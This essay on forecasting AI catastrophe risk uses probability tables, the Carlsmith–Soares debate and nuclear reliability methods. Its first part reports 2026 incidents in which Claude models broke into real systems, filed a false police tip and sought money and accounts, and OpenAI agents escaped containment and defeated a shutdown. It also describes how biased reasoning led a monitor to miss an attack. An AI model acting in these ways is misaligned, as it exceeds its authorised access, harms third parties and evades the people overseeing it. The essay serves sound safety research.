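During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a series of failures by their own models. None came close to a catastrophe, but each is evidence about both premises, usually in opposite directions. When a model does something harmful that its developer didn't want, that is evidence that stronger systems will be misaligned, but the fact that people noticed the failure is also evidence that they will notice problems while they can still act.

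### What Anthropic's models did

The mildest cases appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on protected or paid data, and evaded the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

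A model used a form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Bot Mutiny (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that the tip dated from 18 July and ended up as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

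The tip is some evidence of poor alignment, since a model with good judgement wouldn't need a rule against posing as a witness. But it is only weak evidence for the alignment premise, which concerns systems that seek power. The evidence about correction is mixed. Anthropic found and disclosed the tip, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. But the tip did no harm only because it looked like spam, and Anthropic took two months to notice it. That delay mattered little here, but it could matter a great deal if a system spent the time gathering money and access.

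Anthropic regards these cases as much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July and 9 September. In four incidents during tests of hacking skill, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told the tests were offline.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it revised that account, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers reran the worst incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence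 was unambiguous.

A forecaster who accepted the July explanation would have blamed the people who set up the tests and left the probability of the alignment premise almost unchanged. The September explanation is a reason to raise that probability. In the most serious incident, the model also tried to obtain money and online accounts because they would help it finish the exercise, a small example of seeking resources as a means to another goal. However, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence.

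The investigation is also evidence about societal correction. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January break-in that staff found in August, after gathering files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad.

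Anthropic then tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three break-ins it had studied most closely. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst one, because it concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. The same biased reasoning contributed to the attack and caused a safeguard to miss it. This small-scale example of a shared factor makes an undetected attack more likely than multiplying the average rates of attacks and missed detections would suggest.

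Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case, which outsiders detected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw a Claude model take unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was its standard practice for such tests, but has since stopped allowing it. Its discovery is better evidence for societal correction than a developer's own would be, because it didn't depend on the developer looking or choosing to publish.

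### One incident in numbers

An invented example shows how to combine the good and bad news. Alignment in stronger systems either fails or succeeds, problems are either visible or hidden, and the four combinations are equally likely. If alignment fails, the chance of an early incident is 90% when problems are visible and 20% when they are hidden. If alignment succeeds, the chances are 30% and 10%, since even developers who eventually succeed may have accidents first. Failures go uncorrected 20% of the time when problems are visible and 80% when they are hidden.

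The table follows 400 futures.

| | Futures | Early incident | Incident, then uncorrected failure | No early incident | No incident, then uncorrected failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, visible | 100 | 90 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Fails, hidden | 100 | 20 | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| Succeeds, visible | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Succeeds, hidden | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| All | 400 | 150 | 34 | 250 | 66 |

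Before anyone knows whether there will be an incident, 100 of the 400 futures end in uncorrected failure, so the joint probability is 25%. If an incident occurs, 150 futures remain possible. Alignment fails in 110 of them, so the probability that alignment fails rises from 50% to 73%. Problems are visible in 90 of those 110, so the probability that a failure is visible rises from 50% to 82%, and the probability that it goes uncorrected falls from 50% to 31%. Uncorrected failure occurs in 34 of the 150 futures, so the joint probability is now 22.7%.

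The two effects almost cancel. A forecaster who counted only the good news would leave alignment failure at 50%, multiply it by 31% and get 15%, while one who counted only the bad news would multiply 73% by 50% and get 37%. Optimists and pessimists can therefore cite the same incident and both revise their estimates by much too much.

The January break-in came to light partly by luck, and a lucky discovery could happen almost as easily in a world where most problems stay hidden. The 0.2 in the example assumes that hidden problems rarely produce an incident anyone notices. If it were 0.6, the incident would be much weaker evidence that problems are visible, and it would raise the joint probability to 35%.

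Several incidents can also provide less evidence when they are related. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests from the same outside company, with the same kind of mistake in the setup. They involved four different models, which adds some information, but far less than four unrelated failures would. Treating them as independent would push the chance of alignment failure in the example to 99%.

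### What the responses show

After an incident, most futures in which alignment fails have visible problems, so the joint probability depends heavily on what people do about problems they can see. If the response to the incident is so poor that the forecaster now expects 40% of visible failures to go uncorrected instead of 20%, the joint probability rises to 35%. If the response is good enough to lower the expected share of uncorrected failures to 10%, the joint probability falls to 17%. Either change is larger than the effect of the incident itself, and if the forecaster expects more than 24% of visible failures to go uncorrected, they will be more worried than before the incident.

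Some responses fix only one system or one behaviour. When Anthropic simulated the worst break-in, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In separate work, Anthropic researchers noted substantial progress against blackmail in an older set of tests, but described four further kinds of failure in simulations, including altered records and a hidden code change. These fixes bear mainly on the alignment premise, because they show that engineers can reduce a known fault in models they still control. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could contain a system already in use and seeking power.

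A change of company practice is better evidence about correction, because it can help with faults that nobody has identified yet. OpenAI made several such changes. Axios (2026) reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI paused part of its model development in August after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

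*OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said it would resume once it had validated its fixes and finished more testing. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with further alignment work.

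Correction needs both an alert and a shutdown that work. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly and accepted a costly interruption, but it could not stop the system in the way it had planned. A forecaster who looked only at the alert or only at the shutdown would conclude that correction had simply worked or failed.

Its later changes address that weakness. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments and reported that the company's strongest models, when used to look for ways out of them, found several. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the pause ended on 1 October and described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20%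 compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* covers part of this response, and using that much compute is better evidence of commitment than a statement of concern.

Anthropic also paused some training and moved teams to security work until they met set criteria, according to Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Neither company stopped development altogether.

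Companies can also reverse measures they adopt voluntarily. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse.

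Voluntary restraint counts for less after conditioning, because in one of Carlsmith's scenarios the competition that leads companies to release misaligned systems would also weaken their response. Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described industry leaders who increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, though any company that slowed down alone would fall too far behind. The restraint of 2026 would be better evidence of how companies would act in a future emergency if pausing had meant losing the race.

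A binding public rule could hold up better, because it also applies to competitors. Some rules already exist, and OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. According to the framework, OpenAI applies the risk assessments to models it has released, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. This limited coverage matters because many of the failures of 2026 happened during internal training and testing.

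Governments also showed that they could halt a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own models after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Both actions were binding, but the officials were responding to what the models could do. The cases are therefore weaker evidence that governments would recognise and act on misalignment, especially in a model that appeared to behave well.

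In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask for a slowdown now. The signatures show that many insiders would support having a way to slow development, which is mildly hopeful for correction. But the letter also states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so. Anyone whose estimate assumed that governments could slow the whole industry on request should raise the probability they give the correction premise.

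Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, contains more specific proposals. He opposes a general pause but wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law could improve correction, but the delay in Philadelphia was about two months, so a 60-day wait might be barely long enough to notice a similar problem.

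These are still proposals, and even a law might not work well. Mowshowitz thought an earlier draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A forecaster can reasonably give some probability to a strong law passing and working. But treating the proposal as if it were already in force would lower the probability of the correction premise because of a safeguard that doesn't exist yet.

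### Safety that rests on limited capability

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed its models as of July and found that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. The previous report had rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

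The review was relatively light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

The reviewers' reason for agreeing doesn't support either premise for stronger systems. A model too weak to take over will not take over, whatever its goals are and however poor the safeguards, so the absence of a takeover doesn't show that its goals are good or that the safeguards would hold against a stronger model. In the numerical example, today's models would have the same near-zero chance of causing a catastrophe in all four kinds of future, so the absence of a catastrophe would leave the four exactly as likely as before.

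Limited capability makes current models safer and gives people time to improve alignment and safeguards. A forecaster can count any progress they make in that time. But the limit will disappear as models improve, and people may not notice exactly when. In June, METR (2026) could not put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities with its existing tasks, although it thought the model was roughly in line with the trend. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

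Outsiders can only partly check such judgements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk.

Anthropic's own assessment handles one part of the conditioning well, because it estimates separately how safeguards would work against known and unnoticed misalignment. It considers severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". It judges safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from widespread misalignment that has escaped notice. The lower confidence makes sense, because in the second case the tools for finding misalignment have already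 failed. The assessment is weaker where it uses experience with earlier models as evidence that newer ones have no such problem. If the earlier models behaved well because they could not gain much by behaving badly, that experience will carry over poorly. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

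### When nothing goes visibly wrong

If no early incident occurs, 250 of the example's 400 futures remain. Alignment fails in 90 of them, so the probability of alignment failure falls from 50% to 36%. But problems are hidden in 80 of those 90, so the chance that a failure goes uncorrected rises from 50% to 73%. The joint probability therefore rises slightly, from 25% to 26.4%. A forecaster who lowered the probability of alignment failure to 36% because of the quiet period, but left the chance that a failure goes uncorrected at 50%, would get a joint probability of 18%.

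The effect of finding no problems depends on how hard people looked. If a thorough search would reveal 80% of the problems instead of 20% in futures where alignment fails and problems are normally hidden, and it still found nothing, the joint probability would fall to 9.5%. The absence of known problems is a good reason for optimism after such a search, but a much weaker one when nobody is looking or the searchers share the system's blind spots.

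A gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months, and during that time the absence of an alarm was very weak evidence that no misuse was occurring. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is far better evidence, although the company used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. A model's biased reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors. If Claude has the same weakness as that monitor, it could make the same mistake, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than one would expect from a search of that size.

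The responses to this year's failures will make a future lack of reported incidents harder to interpret. If developers keep their tests offline, fewer models will harm real organisations during testing, even if the models are no better aligned. Reported incidents could also become rarer because models learn to avoid detection, or because companies publish less. Disclosure can bring political trouble, and the Hugging Face incident has already led to a Senate investigation.

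Whether a disclosure is good or bad news also depends on what the reader expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz treated the mistakes that Anthropic admitted in August as mildly good news because he had expected worse, provided the company had not left out anything more serious. A reader who had expected a clean record should have taken the same admissions as bad news.

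## When pessimism is counted twice

After incidents like those of 2026, a forecaster might conclude that companies and governments handle AI badly. That conclusion may justify raising the probabilities of both premises, because a badly run society is more likely to release misaligned systems and less likely to contain them. *Double-counted pessimism* is the error of applying one discouraging reason at full strength to several requirements for survival, without allowing for the chance that the reason is wrong.

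The example with early visibility (V) shows the simplest form. A pessimistic forecaster assumes that failures will stay hidden, puts alignment failure at 0.6 and the chance that nobody corrects it at 0.8, and gets a joint probability of 0.48. The correct figure is 0.26. V has a probability of 0.5 at the start and still 0.25 after alignment has failed, but the forecaster gave it no weight at either step. Someone certain that failures will stay hidden would be right to answer 0.48, so we can't recognise the error without knowing how confident the forecaster is in that assumption.

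### Soares's numbers

Nate Soares gives the discouraging reason in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he assigns his own probabilities to the three-premise version of the argument.

| | Soares | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 85% | 65% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 95% | 35% |
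| Misaligned systems in use then cause an existential catastrophe | 95% | 20% |
| All three | 77% | about 5% |

Soares expects alignment to be too hard to finish after the first team has a sufficiently capable system and before somebody deploys one. He doesn't expect it to be harder than anything people have done before, but he does expect people to use that time badly. In one of his examples, a system draws up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, although critics warn that this only hides the problem. In another, a team releases an unsafe system because a government already has a copy and is using it more recklessly. He thinks the future will resemble the bungling of *Catch-22* more than the dutiful heroism of *Saving Private Ryan*, and cites the response to the coronavirus as evidence.

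Soares cites the coronavirus again under the third premise, calling it a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He predicts that governments still won't ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defend that research, while huge business interests support AI. He therefore expects civilisation to waste any warning shot from AI completely.

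Another of his reasons for the third premise doesn't depend on incompetence. He thinks very few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so a large warning shot may never happen.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He also described a case in which a rogue AI kills 50 million people before an extreme effort, such as turning off the whole internet, brings it under control. He could easily imagine research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing clusters. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought such a failure was too specific to be likely.

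Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether a large but survivable failure will occur, which depends on how AI capabilities grow as well as on how sensible people are. Carlsmith was sympathetic to Soares on this point and was considering changing the disempowerment premise to reflect a stronger correlation between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses power entirely. This suggests he thought his original 40% might not have fully accounted for the condition that such damage had occurred.

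Carlsmith also argued that some kinds of incompetence would help. People are suspicious of strange new technology, react strongly to small accidents and regulate heavily, as they have with nuclear power. A clumsy government might miss a subtle flaw during testing and then ban the whole technology after one accident. This clumsiness would make alignment failure more likely but correction easier, so a forecaster who assumed it made both alignment and correction less likely would overstate the risk.

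He also saw little direct link between how hard alignment is and how well society responds. He thought the stronger link was that if alignment proved as hard as Yudkowsky expects, people would learn that Yudkowsky is probably right about other things too.

### Whether the two 95% figures are too high

A shared factor can make two estimates very high without any double counting. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that civilisation is incompetent.

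| | Incompetent (90%) | Competent (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 99% | 60% | 95% |
| Nobody corrects the failure, given that it has happened | 99% | 50% | 96% |
| Both | 98% | 30% | 91% |

If alignment fails, the probability of incompetence rises from 90% to 94%, so the chance that nobody corrects the failure should be high. Soares's second 95% and Kokotajlo's numbers, which rise from one premise to the next, can be sound for the same reason.

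When two premises are this probable, dependence between them has little effect on their joint probability. If each has an average probability of 95%, the joint probability must be between 90% and 95%, however strongly they are correlated. The forecaster's confidence in the shared factor, incompetence, matters much more. Lowering that confidence from 90% to 50% reduces the joint probability in the example from 91% to 64%.

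The forecaster could still count the pandemic twice. Suppose it raised the forecaster's confidence in incompetence from 50% to 90%. Both premises should reflect the 90%. But if the forecaster recalls the pandemic at the second premise and updates on it again, confidence rises to about 99% and the joint probability to 94%. This cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 8.8% to 6.2%. Soares mentions the pandemic under both premises, which is compatible with either method.

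He suspected that his numbers were too low. When he quickly assigned probabilities to the six-premise version, he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He read the drop from 77% as a sign that he had not raised his later probabilities enough. The extra premise about incentives can't explain the drop, since he gave it 100%. The two sets of numbers are inconsistent, but we can't tell from that which set is wrong.

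### When survival has several requirements

Soares also thought that Carlsmith's argument invited the multiple stage fallacy, since answers of about 50% at every step put the probability of catastrophe near 1 in 8 for three steps or 1 in 64 for six. Carlsmith's positive rewording has the same problem, because any one of its reasons for survival is enough, so answers of about 50% to each make survival look almost certain.

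Soares wanted Carlsmith to consider an argument in which survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on several conditions. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. These probabilities were not his own estimates.

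This argument can go wrong in the same way as the one it answers, because successes are correlated too. The next table divides the 100 futures of the V example by whether alignment succeeds and whether society could correct a failure. It assumes that society's ability depends only on V.

| | Society could correct a failure | Society could not |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds | 36 | 24 |
| Alignment fails | 14 | 26 |

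Suppose survival required both successful alignment and a society able to correct failures. If their average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, multiplying them gives a 0.30 chance of survival. The correct figure is 0.36, because both successes are more common when failures are visible early. The 0.06 difference is the same covariance that made the joint risk 0.26 instead of 0.20.

The error grows with the number of requirements. If survival had ten requirements, each with an 80% chance when V holds and a 20% chance when it doesn't, multiplying the averages would give about 0.1%, while the true chance would be 5.4%.

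Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) answered this criticism in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He lists about fifteen things that need to go right. For example, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, organisations have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, and the leading team has to avoid leaking its technology. He puts the chance of ruin above 90%, but he agrees that multiplying the chances of success for each item would give too low a figure for survival. All the items depend on humanity's general competence, so solving one problem is evidence that people can solve the others. He says his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about that competence, however many problems he lists.

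This is the right kind of correction, but the floor is slightly too high because a competent civilisation could still fail. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is much more competent than it looks, and a competent humanity would have a 70% chance of surviving, the floor on its chance of survival is 7%.

### The chance of reaching a safe state

Lifland proposed estimating the chance of reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compared this to board games, where players aim for positions from which they will probably win. His own six probabilities multiply to 30%. But he worried that Carlsmith's premises lead people to imagine one dangerous system, or one group of them, when safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys a dangerous system.

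Carlsmith replied that aiming for a nearly ideal future would bring in matters outside his report, such as people misusing aligned AI. He agreed it was important to ask whether the world would reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that even a forecast limited to obvious catastrophes needs some idea of which states would be stable.

The proposal is a useful check on optimism, because a forecaster who expects society to survive one developer's failure still has to consider whether the next developer will fail. But it can also lead the forecaster to count the same pessimism twice. Suppose safety requires 20 developers all to avoid a fatal mistake, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If their chances are independent, all 20 succeed 36% of the time. If the 95% is instead an average over two equally likely worlds, with a 99% chance for each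 developer in one and 91% in the other, all 20 succeed 48% of the time. Developers that share good methods or face the same regulator will tend to succeed together. Forecasters who argue that humanity gets only one attempt at alignment need to make the same allowance for shared causes when they list many separate things that must work the first time.

### Safeguards that can replace each other

In the V example, humanity survives if either alignment or societal correction succeeds. If alignment works, society has nothing to correct, and if it fails, society may still correct the failure. Humanity therefore survives in 74 of the 100 futures. Someone who assumed that survival required both would count only the 36 futures in which both succeed, and would put the risk at 64% instead of 26%. This error is far larger than the one from ignoring correlation.

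Carlsmith made this objection to the three-requirement argument. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He thought the answer would depend mainly on how likely humanity is to need all three. If humanity is certain to survive when all three hold and has a 30% chance otherwise, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

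Soares's longer list has a similar weakness, and he partly concedes it. Very good technical solutions might make up for a badly run team or poor international coordination, so some items can compensate for others. A commenter on his post also objected that it assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. That assumption puts the probability of the correction premise near 100%. Another commenter noted that the list leaves out the possibility that warning shots lead to a huge effort to avert disaster. Soares discusses warning shots and dismisses this hope as wishful thinking, but even a low probability would have to appear in the calculation.

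Forgetting a safeguard has the same effect as treating it as useless. Dung (2025) argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, because the list may be incomplete. A list of premises leading to catastrophe gives a lower bound, because there may be other routes. Dung recommends using both. But these are bounds only if the probabilities are properly conditional, and it is uncertain whether the probabilities in Adelstein's list of ways to survive are.

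Dung's example of a missing safeguard is a world with many superhuman AI systems. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe how aligned systems might then restrain misaligned ones, and they are happy to add this safeguard to their list. But they doubt that omitting it made their estimate much too high. They compare their task to predicting whether a friend will come to a party, where you can usually list the main reasons the friend might stay away. Adding a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would halve their 6.25% estimate. But that 50% would have to be its chance of working after alignment has failed, when, as Carlsmith pointed out to Aschenbrenner, there may be no aligned systems to help.

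Most disasters don't fit purely into a list of conditions that must all hold or a list of routes that would each be enough. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. Adding up the probabilities of separate routes can overstate the risk, as the forum user TFD describes in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If ten routes to catastrophe can't occur together and each has a probability of 3%, the total is 30%. Someone who rounds each up to 5%, which still sounds modest, gets 50%. The total will also be too high if the routes overlap, for instance if one future in which a weak government ignores a dangerous system appears under both "bad regulation" and "ignored warnings".

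### Charging twice for correlation

A forecaster can also overcorrect. In the V example, the correct calculation is 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26, and the 0.65 already accounts for what alignment failure implies about V. Someone who then adds the covariance of 0.06 because the premises are correlated gets 0.32. The covariance should be added only when the calculation starts from unconditional averages.

Grossi's increase from 6.25% to about 9.4% counts the same pessimism twice if Cappelen and colleagues already allowed for the loss of trustworthy AI overseers when they chose 50% for oversight. Raising Carlsmith's or Adelstein's total would be the same mistake if their numbers were fully conditional.

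Another way to overcorrect is to treat correlated safeguards as if they always failed together. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques can share one without both failing every time it occurs. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a sudden jump in AI capability, and each of two safeguards has a 50% chance of failing if the jump happens and no chance otherwise. Each safeguard then has a 10% chance of failing overall. If their failures are independent once the jump has happened, the chance that both fail is 5%. Assuming full independence would give 1%, while assuming perfect correlation would give 10%, twice the correct figure.

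### A ban with thirteen conditions

The LessWrong essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* reaches a pessimistic conclusion while avoiding two of these errors. Its author had published a paper arguing that, under six assumptions, a sufficiently advanced AI planning over the long term would cause everyone to die. The essay estimates the chance that humanity escapes this outcome.

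One route to survival is a set of laws against the dangerous kinds of AI, which has thirteen conditions:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The EU passes such a law | 90% |
| China passes one | 75% |
| The US, the UK, India, Canada, Australia and Switzerland each pass one | 60% each |
| Saudi Arabia and Israel each pass one | 50% each |
| Iran and Russia each pass one, or nobody able to build advanced AI wants to live there | 50% each |
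| The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber finds nowhere he wants to move where he may work on such systems, or retires before he can build one | 50% |

If these conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all thirteen would be about 0.1%. The author puts it at 30%, because the conditions could be highly correlated. A frightening incident or an agreement between the major powers could lead many countries to act together, and once the other twelve conditions hold, Schmidhuber would have few places left to go. Even with perfect correlation, the chance couldn't exceed 50%, the lowest of the individual figures. The 30% is a judgement within that range, and the author doesn't explain how they chose it.

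The author then gives a 20% chance that governments pass these laws and enforce them successfully, which implies about a two in three chance that enforcement succeeds once the laws exist. The other routes to survival are alternatives to this one, so the author adds their probabilities.

| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments pass and enforce the laws | 20% |
| A group acting without some governments' permission stops dangerous AI, using conventional means or less advanced AI | 15% |
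| Such a group stops it using dangerously advanced AI | 13% |
| Nobody is careless, even without laws | 3% |
| The paper's assumptions reliably fail | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

This leaves a 39% risk. If the author had multiplied the thirteen conditions as if they were independent, the probability of the legal route would have fallen to almost zero and the risk would have risen to about 59%.

Adding the probabilities of the routes favours a high estimate of survival, because it assumes that no two routes ever occur together. The author does this deliberately, and also uses optimistic probabilities for each route, so that 39% can serve as a minimum estimate of the risk. The last two routes apply only if nobody has stopped dangerous AI, which has a probability of 52% on these figures. Multiplying their probabilities by 52% would raise the risk to 45%.

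The minimum still depends on the list of routes being complete. Based on the earlier paper's argument, the author assumes that humanity doesn't survive if all five fail. A missing route with a 10% chance of saving humanity after the other five failed would lower the 39% to about 35%, the figure in the essay's title.

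## Rules for conditioning that avoid both errors

The estimate with thirteen laws rightly does not treat them as independent, but its 30% figure then had to come from judgement. Four rules can make such judgements easier to reach and for others to check. Nuclear reactor safety analysts have worked on a similar problem since about 1980, and some of their methods help here, although they study operators in control rooms and have far better data than any AI forecaster.

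### Describe the failed world first

Before estimating the correction premise, a forecaster should write a short description of a world in which alignment has failed. It should cover what the developers built, how they missed the fault, who now relies on the system and what people know about it. The forecaster should then go through every reason to expect society to cope, remove any that this failure refutes, discount any it weakens, and base the estimate on what remains.

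One description of the failure is rarely enough, because alignment can fail in several ways. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if alignment fails, there is a 50% chance that the system deceived its testers, a 30% chance that the developers knew the danger and released it anyway, and a 20% chance that they made an honest mistake. If the chances that nobody corrects these failures are 80%, 60% and 30% respectively, the weighted average is 64%. The forecaster would have written 30% after picturing only the honest mistake, or 80% after picturing only the deception.

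*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives reactor analysts a checklist for this step, covering how one human error changes the circumstances of the next. An error can leave less time for the next task, come with a mistaken belief that persists, or tie up people and equipment. All three have counterparts in AI. A misaligned system may have spent months gathering money and access, officials may still trust the tests it passed, and the few experts who understand it may already be dealing with another emergency.

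Kichline and colleagues also warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first error. If everyone knows that governments react slowly, the ordinary estimate of society's response already includes that slowness, so alignment failure is no reason to add it again. AI forecasters have to adapt this advice because they are unsure about many of the conditions. If a forecaster doesn't know whether governments are slow, a failure that prompt regulation would have prevented is evidence that they are, and the forecaster should change the estimate.

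It helps to publish how conditioning changed each estimate. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities and estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They also listed how conditioning had changed their views. For example, they thought a world on its way to such AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world, but would face higher risks of war and disruptive regulation. They mostly gave only the direction of each change, but even that is more informative than just calling the probabilities conditional. A forecaster of AI risk could go further by publishing both numbers, such as a 40% chance that society fails to contain a power-seeking system in general and a 64% chance once alignment has failed, and explaining the difference.

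The weakness of this rule is that a vivid description of the failure can make a forecaster overcorrect. Someone who has just imagined a brilliant deceiver may strike out every reason for hope, including some that the deception leaves intact. One protection is to write a sentence for each deleted reason explaining how the failure refutes it. If the forecaster can't write that sentence, the reason should stay, perhaps with less weight.

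### Levels of dependence in reactor safety

A forecaster may know that alignment failure should raise the next estimate but not by how much. Reactor analysts use a method from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final version 1983). Suppose an operator leaves a valve closed, and a colleague who should notice and reopen it also fails. Let N be the chance that the colleague fails, estimated without considering the first error. The handbook defines five levels of dependence between the two errors and gives a formula for each.

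| Dependence | Chance of the second failure after the first | If N = 0.2 | If N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure. Certain failure gets a weight of one twentieth at low dependence, one seventh at moderate dependence and one half at high dependence. When N is small, even low dependence makes the second failure much more likely: six times as likely if N is 0.01.

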